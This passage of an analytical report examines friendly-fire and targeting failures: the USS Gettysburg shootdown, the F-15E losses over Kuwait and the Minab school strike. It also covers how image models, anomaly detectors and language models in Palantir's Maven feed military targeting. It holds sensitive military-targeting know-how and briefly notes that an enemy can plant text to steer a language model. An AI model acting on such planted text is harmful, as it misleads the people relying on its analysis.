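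Whether to fire depends on these probabilities and on how bad each mistake would be. If ignoring a real missile would be ten times as bad as shooting down a friend, the break-even point is a 9% chance that the contact is a missile. A contact that is 82% likely to be friendly has an 18% chance of being a missile, which is still above the break-even point. Knowing about the faulty equipment helps because it gives the crew a reason to look for other evidence while there is time, for example by calling the aircraft by radio or asking the carrier which jets are still out.

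### The USS Gettysburg shootdown

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. Another missed the second jet by about 100 feet. The Navy released its investigation a year later, with many passages blacked out.

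Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the carrier and the ships and aircraft operating with it. It had reached the Red Sea only on 18 December, and its equipment was already unreliable. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, investigators found that Link 16 had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks and had dropped out many times in the preceding days and hours. Sailors also described intermittent IFF faults in which the display showed stale replies, no Mode 5 replies, or replies that did not match the tracks on the Cooperative Engagement Capability, the Navy's radar-sharing network. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports second-hand, from an account of the investigation, that the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day.

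According to Air Force Times, the strike group launched its first attack on Houthi forces in Yemen at about 5 pm UTC. Link 16 went down at about 6 pm UTC and came back just after 9 pm. The Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. Gettysburg's captain told investigators that this had surprised him and that he had called his superiors to express concern.

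Several things went wrong as the jets returned. A new watch took over in the cruiser's combat information centre, the room where the crew tracks aircraft and directs weapons. The new operators did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). A helicopter was landing on the ship, so the crew kept the main air-search radar's coverage reduced until shortly before the shooting. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that an E-2D Hawkeye, an aircraft that carries a large radar to extend the group's view, also had a radar fault.

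The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The two Super Hornets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the watch took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The ship fired one SM-2 missile at each between 11:25 and 11:26 pm. It also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

The mistaken belief about the landings could have outweighed almost any other evidence. Suppose it had led the watch to put the odds that the object was a friend at 1 to 99 instead of 9 to 1. If IFF failed half the time and the flight path was ten times as likely for a returning jet, the chance that it was a friend would have been 5% instead of 98%. These odds are illustrative, but they show why correcting the IFF display alone might not have stopped the launch.

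At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly aircraft, on a contact the group had treated as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off the engagement. The second missile followed the first by about a minute, so only an immediate order could have prevented its launch. But the delay left the third jet at risk after people in the group had begun to suspect friendly fire.

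### Equipment, training and command

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shooting to a lack of joint training, group cohesion and "forceful backup" (strongly challenging a mistaken decision). It does not mention equipment. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article lists the IFF and radar faults. The investigation itself, as TWZ quotes it, lists the condition of the ship's IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances that led to the shooting.

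Investigators still put most of the responsibility on people. They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that he had low situational awareness, which his team failed to restore. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that crews across the group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the incident. They also concluded that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the shot at the second jet.

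Poor preparation made those failures more likely. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise at sea to two days. The cruiser did not help plan the strikes, and some of the units involved never received the air wing's air defence briefing. Members of the watch therefore did not understand when or how the jets would return. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up from the poor state of the equipment and the group's lack of proficiency.

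Better fusion could have addressed some of these causes:

| Cause | Type | What better fusion could have done |
|---|---|---|
| IFF faults that the new watch did not know about | Equipment and the handover between watches | Warned that known friends were not replying |
| Link 16 losses and faulty position messages | Equipment | Kept each friend's last position on the display and shown its age |
| Reduced radar coverage and the Hawkeye's fault | Equipment and timing | Marked the gap and used any other ship's radar that covered it |
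| The belief that all aircraft had landed | Command and communication | Compared the carrier's launches with its landings |
| A plan that the cruiser's watch did not understand | Command | Shown the expected return times and routes |
| Little time together and a shortened exercise | Training | Nothing |
| No effective challenge and no prompt cease-fire order | Training and command | Raised an alarm about conflicting labels, though someone still had to act |

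A count of the jets still in the air might have been the most useful addition. If a carrier launches 20 jets and recovers 17, three are still in the air, and any unidentified contact on the landing route could be one of them. The count doesn't depend on IFF or radar, and the carrier could pass it on by voice if the data link failed. An alarm for conflicting labels would have helped only if another unit had labelled the jets as friendly before the cruiser fired.

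The three-hour Link 16 outage ended more than two hours before the launch, which weakens it as an explanation. It could still have had an effect if operators kept relying on positions and labels from before or during the outage. The later faults in IFF and the position messages are more direct causes. Air Force Times reports that investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. A health warning on the display could have corrected that belief.

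Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the Navy released its findings, went too far in arguing that a working Cooperative Engagement Capability would have removed any chance of friendly fire. The investigation found that IFF replies were not matching the network's tracks, which gives some support to the concern about the network. But the group already had enough information to recognise the jets, and better data would not have made anyone challenge the captain.

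The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system and started 15 training initiatives, according to officials, who told reporters they had found the same IFF software problem across the fleet. They did not describe how crews would learn about future faults. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators also criticised sailors for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

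### The F-15Es over Kuwait

Three US Air Force F-15E Strike Eagles went down over Kuwait at about 7 am local time on 2 March 2026, on the third day of the American war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived.

CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down the jets during a battle that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that the cause was under investigation. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the losses were not from enemy fire. Kuwait's defence ministry said its forces had confronted hostile targets around dawn, then reported that several American aircraft had crashed. Kuwait's military later mentioned "joint technical measures" without describing them.

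Anonymous accounts go further. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter who said that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. The Wall Street Journal cited three people familiar with initial reports who said a single F/A-18 had shot down all three jets. A March article in TWZ repeated that account but could not confirm it. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) noted the similar accounts in the Journal and Air & Space Forces Magazine. Those two accounts may not be independent, because both could come from the same people or the same initial report.

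The damage and the crews' survival give some separate support for an attack by another aircraft, but they don't explain why its pilot fired. Images on social media appeared to show one F-15E with its tail on fire and both vertical stabilisers missing. A former Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crews' survival suggested a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind.

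The former pilot also said that a pilot normally sends an IFF query first and, if no friendly reply comes back, moves in to identify the aircraft by sight. Even an aircraft with its transponder off isn't a legitimate target unless it shows hostile intent. When the magazine published its account, it was unclear whether the F-15Es' IFF systems were on.

Iran has offered its own explanation. In June its state television interviewed three men who said they had flown two F-5 fighters below 50 feet, in radio silence, to bomb Camp Buehring, a US Army base in Kuwait. They said the raid confused the Kuwaitis so badly that one of their fighters shot down the American F-15Es (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). The men's faces were hidden, and they wore no rank or unit badges. They dated the raid to the second day of the war, but the F-15Es went down on the morning of the third. CENTCOM's statement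 confirms that Iranian aircraft took part in attacks at the time. But the Iranian pilots could not have known what a Kuwaiti pilot saw or heard, and Iran had an obvious interest in claiming credit.

No published investigation has established the cause. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses and gives no explanation. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (September 2026) also reported that public information had not fully explained the misidentification.

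Some commentators have gone beyond this evidence. Laird, in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, writes that Kuwaiti operators with a cluttered radar picture mistook the F-15Es for Iranian threats. New Lines Magazine used the incident to warn about AI systems, but acknowledged that the cause might not emerge soon. A cluttered or fragmented picture could have caused the incident, but so could a faulty transponder, a wrong code, a wrong label from a ground controller or a pilot who skipped the query. Each would need a different remedy. To identify the cause, investigators would need the IFF records of all the aircraft, the tracks and labels on the Kuwaiti displays, and recordings of what controllers told the pilots.

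The same uncertainty applies to a more recent loss. On 4 December 2026 a US Air Force F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after what CENTCOM's preliminary assessment called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The pilot ejected and survived. Both aircraft were American, so a barrier between allied networks is an unlikely explanation, but a full investigation is still under way. Iranian officials had blamed another US aircraft before the Americans confirmed it (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*), so a claim that serves Iran's interests needs checking but may still be true. The Pentagon has also said it will now use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire", so anyone who searches its records for such cases will need both terms.

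## Checking stored records against present conditions

An aircraft can answer an IFF query, and its track shows how it moves. A building provides no such evidence, so its label on a combined picture usually comes from a database. The picture shows stored records of buildings, military units and protected sites on the same map as live tracks, so a building label that nobody has checked for ten years can appear beside a track that is ten seconds old.

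### Old facts on a new display

Suppose a port's display refreshes every four seconds and shows an airliner, three ships and a warehouse labelled "fuel store". The label comes from a 2014 survey, and the warehouse has since become a night shelter. If the building caught fire, a crew relying on the display would bring foam for burning fuel and would not expect people to be asleep inside.

The clock on the display shows when the software last drew the map, but the crew needs to know when somebody last looked at the building. Copying can hide that date. If another agency imports the port's records in 2026, its database may give 2026 as the date of every entry. The position checks that expose a bad track can't detect this kind of outdated record, because the warehouse is still where the record places it and only its use has changed.

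If a share r of buildings changes use each year, the chance that a record is still right after t years is:

chance still right = (1 − r)ᵗ

If r is 2%, about 18% of records are wrong after ten years. An agency that can tolerate errors in 5% of records would have to check each building about every two and a half years. The record of a truck-mounted radar that moves on 30% of days has a 5% chance of being wrong after about three and a half hours, so a single expiry period for the whole database would be far too long for the radar or needlessly short for the warehouse.

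### Dates, expiry and corrections

Every fact needs the date someone observed it, stored separately from the dates people entered or reviewed it. A building's location and its use need separate dates, because a new photograph may confirm only one of them. When software combines several facts into a conclusion, the conclusion is only as current as the oldest of them.

An expired record should stay on the map with a changed status, since a bunker that nobody has photographed for three years is probably still a bunker. The safe status depends on what the record is for. A military label should lapse to "unverified" so nobody can use it to justify an attack, but an entry that protects a hospital should remain in force until someone confirms that the hospital is no longer there.

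Corrections have to reach the authoritative record, the one that other systems treat as official. Few people should have permission to change it, but any analyst who sees a problem should be able to mark it as disputed. Each dispute needs an owner, a deadline and a recorded decision. Other systems should look up the authoritative record each time they need it, and any that keep copies need a way to receive corrections. The provenance records described earlier can identify target lists and reports that already contain the old fact.

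Checks against new imagery and public maps work best when software runs them on every record. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records are wrong, and an automated comparison of old and new images flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. Analysts would have 67 records to examine instead of 1,000. At 20 minutes each, that is about 22 hours, or less than three hours for a team of eight. The comparison would miss two wrong records, and a search of public maps might catch one of them.

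Public maps contain mistakes too, and an enemy could label an arms depot as a school. A conflict between sources should therefore block use of the record until a named person has examined the conflict and written down a reason for their decision. A warning is weaker because a busy user can dismiss it. The block needn't stop anyone from responding to a launcher that is firing at them, since they are relying on a live observation.

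### The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the country's south-east. Staff had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were calling parents to collect their children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound, which included a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The US military's initial assessments supported reports that the United States was responsible, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, though President Trump said in June that he didn't think it was.

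The number of deaths is still uncertain. Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet on the day of the strike, and many bodies were unrecognisable. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count. The Associated Press gives counts from state media and from Airwars, a London-based group that tracks civilian casualties. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) quotes an Iranian ambassador, and a July letter from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cites other reports.

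| Who gave the figure | Total deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 of the 157 people it has identified |
| Iranian state media | About 150 the next day, later 168 | No separate figure |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | No total | 150 students |
| US senators, citing reports | At least 175 | About 120 |

Airwars' figure has the advantage that the group matched names and identities to 157 of the dead. The prosecutor's total is only one lower and includes an unborn child.

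The building was once part of the Guard's base, and accounts differ slightly on when that changed. The Associated Press puts the conversion more than a decade ago, while ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* dates the dividing wall and the school's separate entrance to 2016. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation that found the separation complete by 2017. A 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

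In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used the old data to produce the strike coordinates.

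Those reviews may have made the record look more reliable than it was. Checking the same old entry again adds almost no evidence, much like repeating an IFF query through one faulty antenna, so a review should count as further evidence only if someone looked at something new.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, by which time the wall was up and the playground markings were visible from space. If both reports are right, the age of the imagery can't fully explain the mistake. The analyst who wrote the note recognised the change at about that time, so newer pictures would have helped only if somebody had examined them to see how the building was being used.

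Two later checks could still have caught the error. Target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is optional under American doctrine. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started vetting them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign.

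The other check was a final human review, normally 24 to 48 hours before a strike. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reviewers who notice an anomaly can send the target for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. This is partly circular, because the comparison would itself reveal most anomalies. If reviewers notice a fifth of changed sites unaided and the comparison detects 90% of the changes sent to it, it would catch fewer than four of the 20 wrong records in the earlier example, compared with 18 if it were run on every target.

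Commanders may also have had a more general warning. According to The Jerusalem Post, CNN reported in July that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on possible targets for the sake of "expediency". If that is true, part of the dating system worked, because somebody knew the records were old, but people used them anyway.

### MIDB, MARS and the no-strike list

The official target database, the Defense Intelligence Agency's Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. An analyst's discovery changes the record only if someone types it in, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. The problem extended beyond Iran to Syria, where some target data in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

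The agency is replacing MIDB with an automated system called MARS (Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System). The Decoder reports that the change is years behind schedule and that GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. When asked about the strike, an agency spokesperson referred to the thorough analysis of its assigned analysts and did not directly address the delay.

Automation would remove the retyping, but MARS would still need the rules described above. If engineers copied MIDB's entries without their observation dates, MARS would contain the old errors, and analysts couldn't tell how old the entries were. Until the transfer is complete, analysts also have to know which of the two databases is authoritative for each record. A correction made only in the other database would be lost the way the 2019 note was.

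The Pentagon keeps a separate no-strike list of protected sites such as hospitals, schools and mosques. Software can compare the coordinates of every target with those of every protected site, so checking against a current list could have caught the error even with MIDB unchanged. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. Staff cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then stopped the centre's work on updating it. The centre shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to a July 2026 article in The Intercept.

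### The dispute over AI

Early reports focused on outdated intelligence. In March, two sources told Reuters that the officials who prepared the targets appeared to have used it. Schwartz reports in *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* that investigators did not yet understand how the intelligence had reached Central Command or why nobody had verified it.

Albergotti, who spoke to former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, went further and argued that AI was not to blame. The compound was a fixed site, probably from a list that people had built up over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti also argued that an AI system would have been less likely to make this error, because it can compare images and search public information at a scale that people can't. A scan of Iranian business listings, for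 example, turned up the school.

Bloomberg's account in September drew on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary for the Ukrainian outlet Focus, lists faulty intelligence, old satellite images and excessive trust in Palantir's Maven. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Erfan's summary adds that Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes, and that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average.

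The officials cited by Bloomberg also blamed staffing. The Pentagon had cut its teams for reducing civilian harm by about 90%, and nobody from those teams examined the Minab site before the strike. Central Command's own team went from ten people to one, as an August article in The Intercept (2026) also reports.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Erfan said that after the strike the company added functions to Maven that "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target". This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had previously promised one. No public test has measured how many outdated records the new functions find.

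The March and September accounts are easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest. In Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI, but the article describes three failures, including overreliance on AI. None of these accounts shows that an algorithm misidentified the school, which people had recorded as a military building years earlier. According to the September account, staff expected the software to perform a check that it did not perform, which is both a human error and a problem with how the Pentagon introduced the system.

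The role of individual AI models is less clear. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. CBS News could not verify whether anyone used Claude in the school strike. Even if Maven or Claude had put the school on a list, it could have just retrieved the old record. Logs of what the software retrieved and what staff saw about the age of the data could settle the question, as could the training material that told staff which checks Maven performed.

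Those records are not public. The general who led the investigation submitted findings to Central Command in April. According to Crust News, which is openly hostile to the administration, Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since. The evidence for overreliance on AI therefore consists of what unnamed officials told reporters. The Los Angeles Times, CNN and Bloomberg accounts support one another, but they may share some sources.

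Crust News also reported that in September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The mission said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

Central Command restricted what investigators had learned to a few officers, CNN's sources said. Commanders who were still launching strikes could have used that information, because a stale record in one database is a reason to check the others from the same source. As of early July, the military had not ordered the Defense Intelligence Agency's usual detailed review of the strike. One source said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation, while another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when an agency assessment contradicted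 the president.

### What a link between the databases could have done

The case for linking the databases is strong but limited. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school, and a link could have shown them the 2019 note. A commander might dismiss a general warning about old intelligence that appears on hundreds of targets, but a specific note that one of them now looks like a school is much harder to ignore.

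But a link prevents a strike only if people act on the information it carries. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the software attaches the note to the right building, a 60% chance that a target developer reads it and an 80% chance that the developer then removes the target. The link would prevent the strike 43% of the time. If an unresolved note automatically blocked the target, nobody would have to find the note, and even with a 5% chance that someone wrongly lifted the block, the strike would be prevented 86% of the time. These probabilities are invented, but the repeated reviews and the reported decision to ignore warnings suggest that the human steps were weak.

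Senator Kaine of Virginia asked Hegseth about those steps in a July letter, including what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target and what happens to the target afterwards (Kaine, 2026). Connecting two databases would not settle either question, and it would not help with changed buildings that no analyst had noticed. An automatic check against public maps, which some targeting experts proposed to the Los Angeles Times, would be more useful for those buildings.

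Links can also spread an old error. If 12 systems import the same wrong label, all 12 will agree, and any copy that doesn't receive a later correction will remain wrong.

Faster processing increases the damage from wrong records even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose 1% of target records are wrong and nobody catches the errors. At 55 targets a day, the rate one Army targeting team reported to GAO, a force would strike a wrong target about every two days. At 1,000 a day, it would strike ten wrong targets a day, and would probably strike several before an investigation of the first could lead to a correction.

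That is an argument against using the saved time only to strike more targets. The same software could compare every record with new imagery, and for fixed sites it could do so before a war begins. The senators wrote that the administration had spent weeks planning the campaign. If checking each target took an hour, 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one 40-hour week. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. But he also described targeting as a neglected career field and said it was already hard to find people for it in 2017. If software flags 67 records out of 1,000, analysts still have to examine those 67.

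## Interpreting the picture with machine learning and human review

Once tracks, labels and stored records are on one map, someone has to work out what they mean, but there is usually too much for people to examine. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, reports that in 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Software therefore makes the first pass. Image models find and label objects, anomaly detectors flag departures from routine, and language models search reports, summarise them and suggest actions. People then review some or all of the results.

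### Image models

An image model learns from pictures in which people have marked the objects of interest. In a new picture, it draws a box around each likely object and attaches a label and a score, such as "missile launcher, 0.9". It can miss a real object or flag something harmless. Raising the minimum score for displaying a box reduces false alarms but increases the number of missed objects.

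Suppose a satellite image covers 10,000 map squares, and 20 of them contain a launcher. With a low cut-off, the model finds 18 launchers but also flags 100 other squares, so only 15% of its flags are right. With a high cut-off, it finds 14 launchers and flags 10 other squares, so 58% of its flags are right, but it misses six launchers instead of two. A tired analyst may prefer the high cut-off, while a commander whose base is within the launchers' range may prefer the low one. The display should show which cut-off is in use.

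Engineers have to calibrate a detection score before 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance. They collect many detections with that score and count how many were right. The result holds only in similar conditions. If 90 of 100 such detections are right in clear weather but only 60 in a dust storm, the display should show 60% during the storm. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for a Georgetown University research centre, reports that soldiers testing an early version of the Maven Smart System noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed. The developers improved it with the soldiers' help. In other cases, operators switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy had dropped.

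Models can also mislabel unfamiliar objects. A model trained on five types of vehicle may label a sixth as whichever type it most resembles, sometimes with a high score. The model needs a "none of these" label, and the display should include the second-highest-scoring label when the scores are close. Reviewers also need to see the picture itself, because they can't check a label without it.

### Anomaly detectors

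An anomaly detector learns what usually happens in a place and flags whatever differs most. Suppose 5,000 ships pass through a strait in a month and the detector flags the most unusual 1%. If ten ships are smuggling and half of them behave oddly enough to be flagged, five of the 50 flagged ships are smugglers. The other 45 may have had engine trouble or steered around a storm. The detector misses the other five smugglers because they kept to the shipping lane and looked routine.

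The detector's model of routine traffic also goes out of date. A detector trained on winter traffic may flag an entire fishing fleet in spring. Continual retraining fixes that, but if smugglers change their habits slowly enough, the detector can learn to treat their behaviour as routine. Faults from earlier steps can also look like strange behaviour. A swapped label makes a tanker seem to change speed abruptly, and a broken receiver makes a ship seem to have switched off its transponder.

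The detector measures how rare the ship's behaviour is, not how likely the ship is to be smuggling, so "Suspicion: 98%" is a poor way to display its results. A better message would be "Slowed from 14 knots to 3 outside the lane. This happens on about one passage in 400 here." The display should show the weather and the state of the receivers beside this message, since either may explain the flag.

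### Language models

A language model learns from large amounts of text and writes a reply to a request. It can search reports by meaning, so an analyst who asks about bridging equipment also finds a report that mentions pontoons on lorries. It can also condense 40 reports into a page and propose what to do next.

*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a trial in which Microsoft's Copilot assistant summarised a handbook and a mission report well, but some of its answers changed for no apparent reason. The paper identifies this as a major concern for military use.

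Errors in summaries are hard to spot because the text still reads well. Suppose a patrol reports "a possible launcher near the bridge" at 06:10, and two headquarters forward the message. A model then writes, "Three reports confirm a launcher near the bridge." It has dropped the word "possible", counted one observation three times and left out the time. A report can also fill every expected heading and still contain statements that no evidence supports, a danger reflected in the title of *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), which evaluates machine-written situation reports against human-written ones. An enemy can also plant text that steers the model, which requires separate defences.

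When a language model states its certainty as a percentage, that number is generated text like the rest of its output, and nobody should treat it as a measurement unless it has been calibrated. It is more useful to link each sentence to its source report, give the time of observation, and mark any sentence that has no source. Software can also run the same question through the model several times and flag answers that differ, although the model can repeat the same mistake every time. A suggested action should come with its assumptions and the main alternative.

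Uncertainty accumulates when one model's output feeds the next. Suppose a vehicle's image label is 90% likely to be right, the software has a 90% chance of linking the vehicle to the right unit, and the language model then interprets the unit's movement correctly 80% of the time. The chance that all three steps are right is about 65%, but a display that shows only the last figure would show 80%.

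### Maven from sensor feed to strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, initially to sort through drone footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. The Maven Smart System is the platform that users see, while other parts of the project supply its image models.

Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The inputs include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents, as well as records of troops and supplies.

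To combine so many sources, Maven needs a shared data model, a set of definitions that every source must fit. A "vehicle", for example, might always have a position, a time, a source and a status, whichever sensor reported it. Palantir's documentation describes the result as a "live, synchronized view of the Battlespace". Both mistakes and analysts' corrections to labels can reach every user.

Image models then search the drone and satellite feeds and put a yellow box around each potential target. Analysts confirm or reject the labels in the same program, but confirming a label may establish only that an object is a truck. Someone still has to decide whether the truck is hostile, whether a strike would be lawful and whether the target is worth a missile. In the Army exercises that Probasco describes, soldiers practised these as separate steps, from identifying and locating possible targets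 to filtering out the unlawful ones and setting priorities.

After a user selects a target, an algorithm can propose and rank the available aircraft or weapons. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, and the software passes the request up the chain of command. Once officials approve the strike, the user can order it and watch its effects in the same program. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

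Palantir's documentation lists several language-model tools. Maven Threads answers questions about documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can access an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets people build functions without writing code. Another tool searches disclosure policy to help officials decide what they can release to allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of image detections. Most public evidence about these tools comes from Palantir or people who worked on Maven, and a widely cited 2023 demonstration showed planned features in an imaginary scenario.

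Anthropic's Claude was the first language model in Maven. In 2026 the company refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Claude and kept its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which obliges vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to provide models for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of them would work inside Maven. Palantir says its software works with many models, but a replacement will make different mistakes, so earlier test results and users' sense of when to doubt its output may no longer apply.

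### Use in 2026 and current status

US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, according to a White House count that Klare cites. That is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. The total includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets. Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping and called the result "magic on the battlefield". The White House said all the targets were legitimate, but news organisations documented the destruction of civilian sites. The count does not measure how many targets the military identified correctly.

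According to Croxton, Stanley has also said that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now see them within minutes, with detections already marked. The Pentagon is extending Maven to supply chains, budgets and force readiness, partly because the war showed how poorly it could plan against a 90-day picture of its munitions.

Access to the Maven Smart System keeps widening. On 1 October the Marine Corps began offering accounts to authorised personnel at every level (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Palantir's contract for the system has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. The Coast Guard also plans to adopt Maven (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). In Ukraine, the head of the defence ministry's AI centre similarly wants one system to recommend decisions to human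 commanders at every level, from frontline units upwards (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*).

It is less clear who runs Maven. The system belongs to the Pentagon's renamed Super Intelligence Office, but in late November spokespeople would not confirm who directs the programme. An unnamed source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer held the post and that several other senior jobs were vacant. The office's website now lists only its two top officials. Users need to know who is responsible, because somebody has to approve new models, set cut-offs and tell reviewers which checks the software does not perform. Confusion over that last point reportedly contributed to the Minab school strike.

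### What the productivity figures measure

Supporters of Maven rely on a handful of striking comparisons:

| Claim | Who makes it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000 | Probasco, from interviews and an observed exercise | Staff needed for similar performance |
| Ten times as many targets a day | Central Command, speaking to GAO | Targets identified and acted on |
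| A tenfold increase on the first day of the Iran war | CSIS | Targets struck, compared with the time before Maven |
| Ten times the speed from image models and a further fivefold gain from language models | An unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, in Manson's book | Speed of targeting |

The first claim compares the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in its Scarlet Dragon exercises, with the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which many people consider the most efficient in American history. The exercises progress from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Between June 2023 and February 2024, Probasco and colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise to learn how the Army had built the system. They deliberately left out details of how it performs.

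The study doesn't define "performance" or give an accuracy figure for either cell, so readers can't tell how often the 20 people chose a wrong target or missed a real one. It also compares exercises with a war, in which an enemy hides and mistakes kill people. The figure of 20 counts only the targeting cell, but company engineers worked beside the soldiers and at least 21 software firms contributed to the system. The Army had hired a company to test the software continuously, so accuracy figures probably exist.

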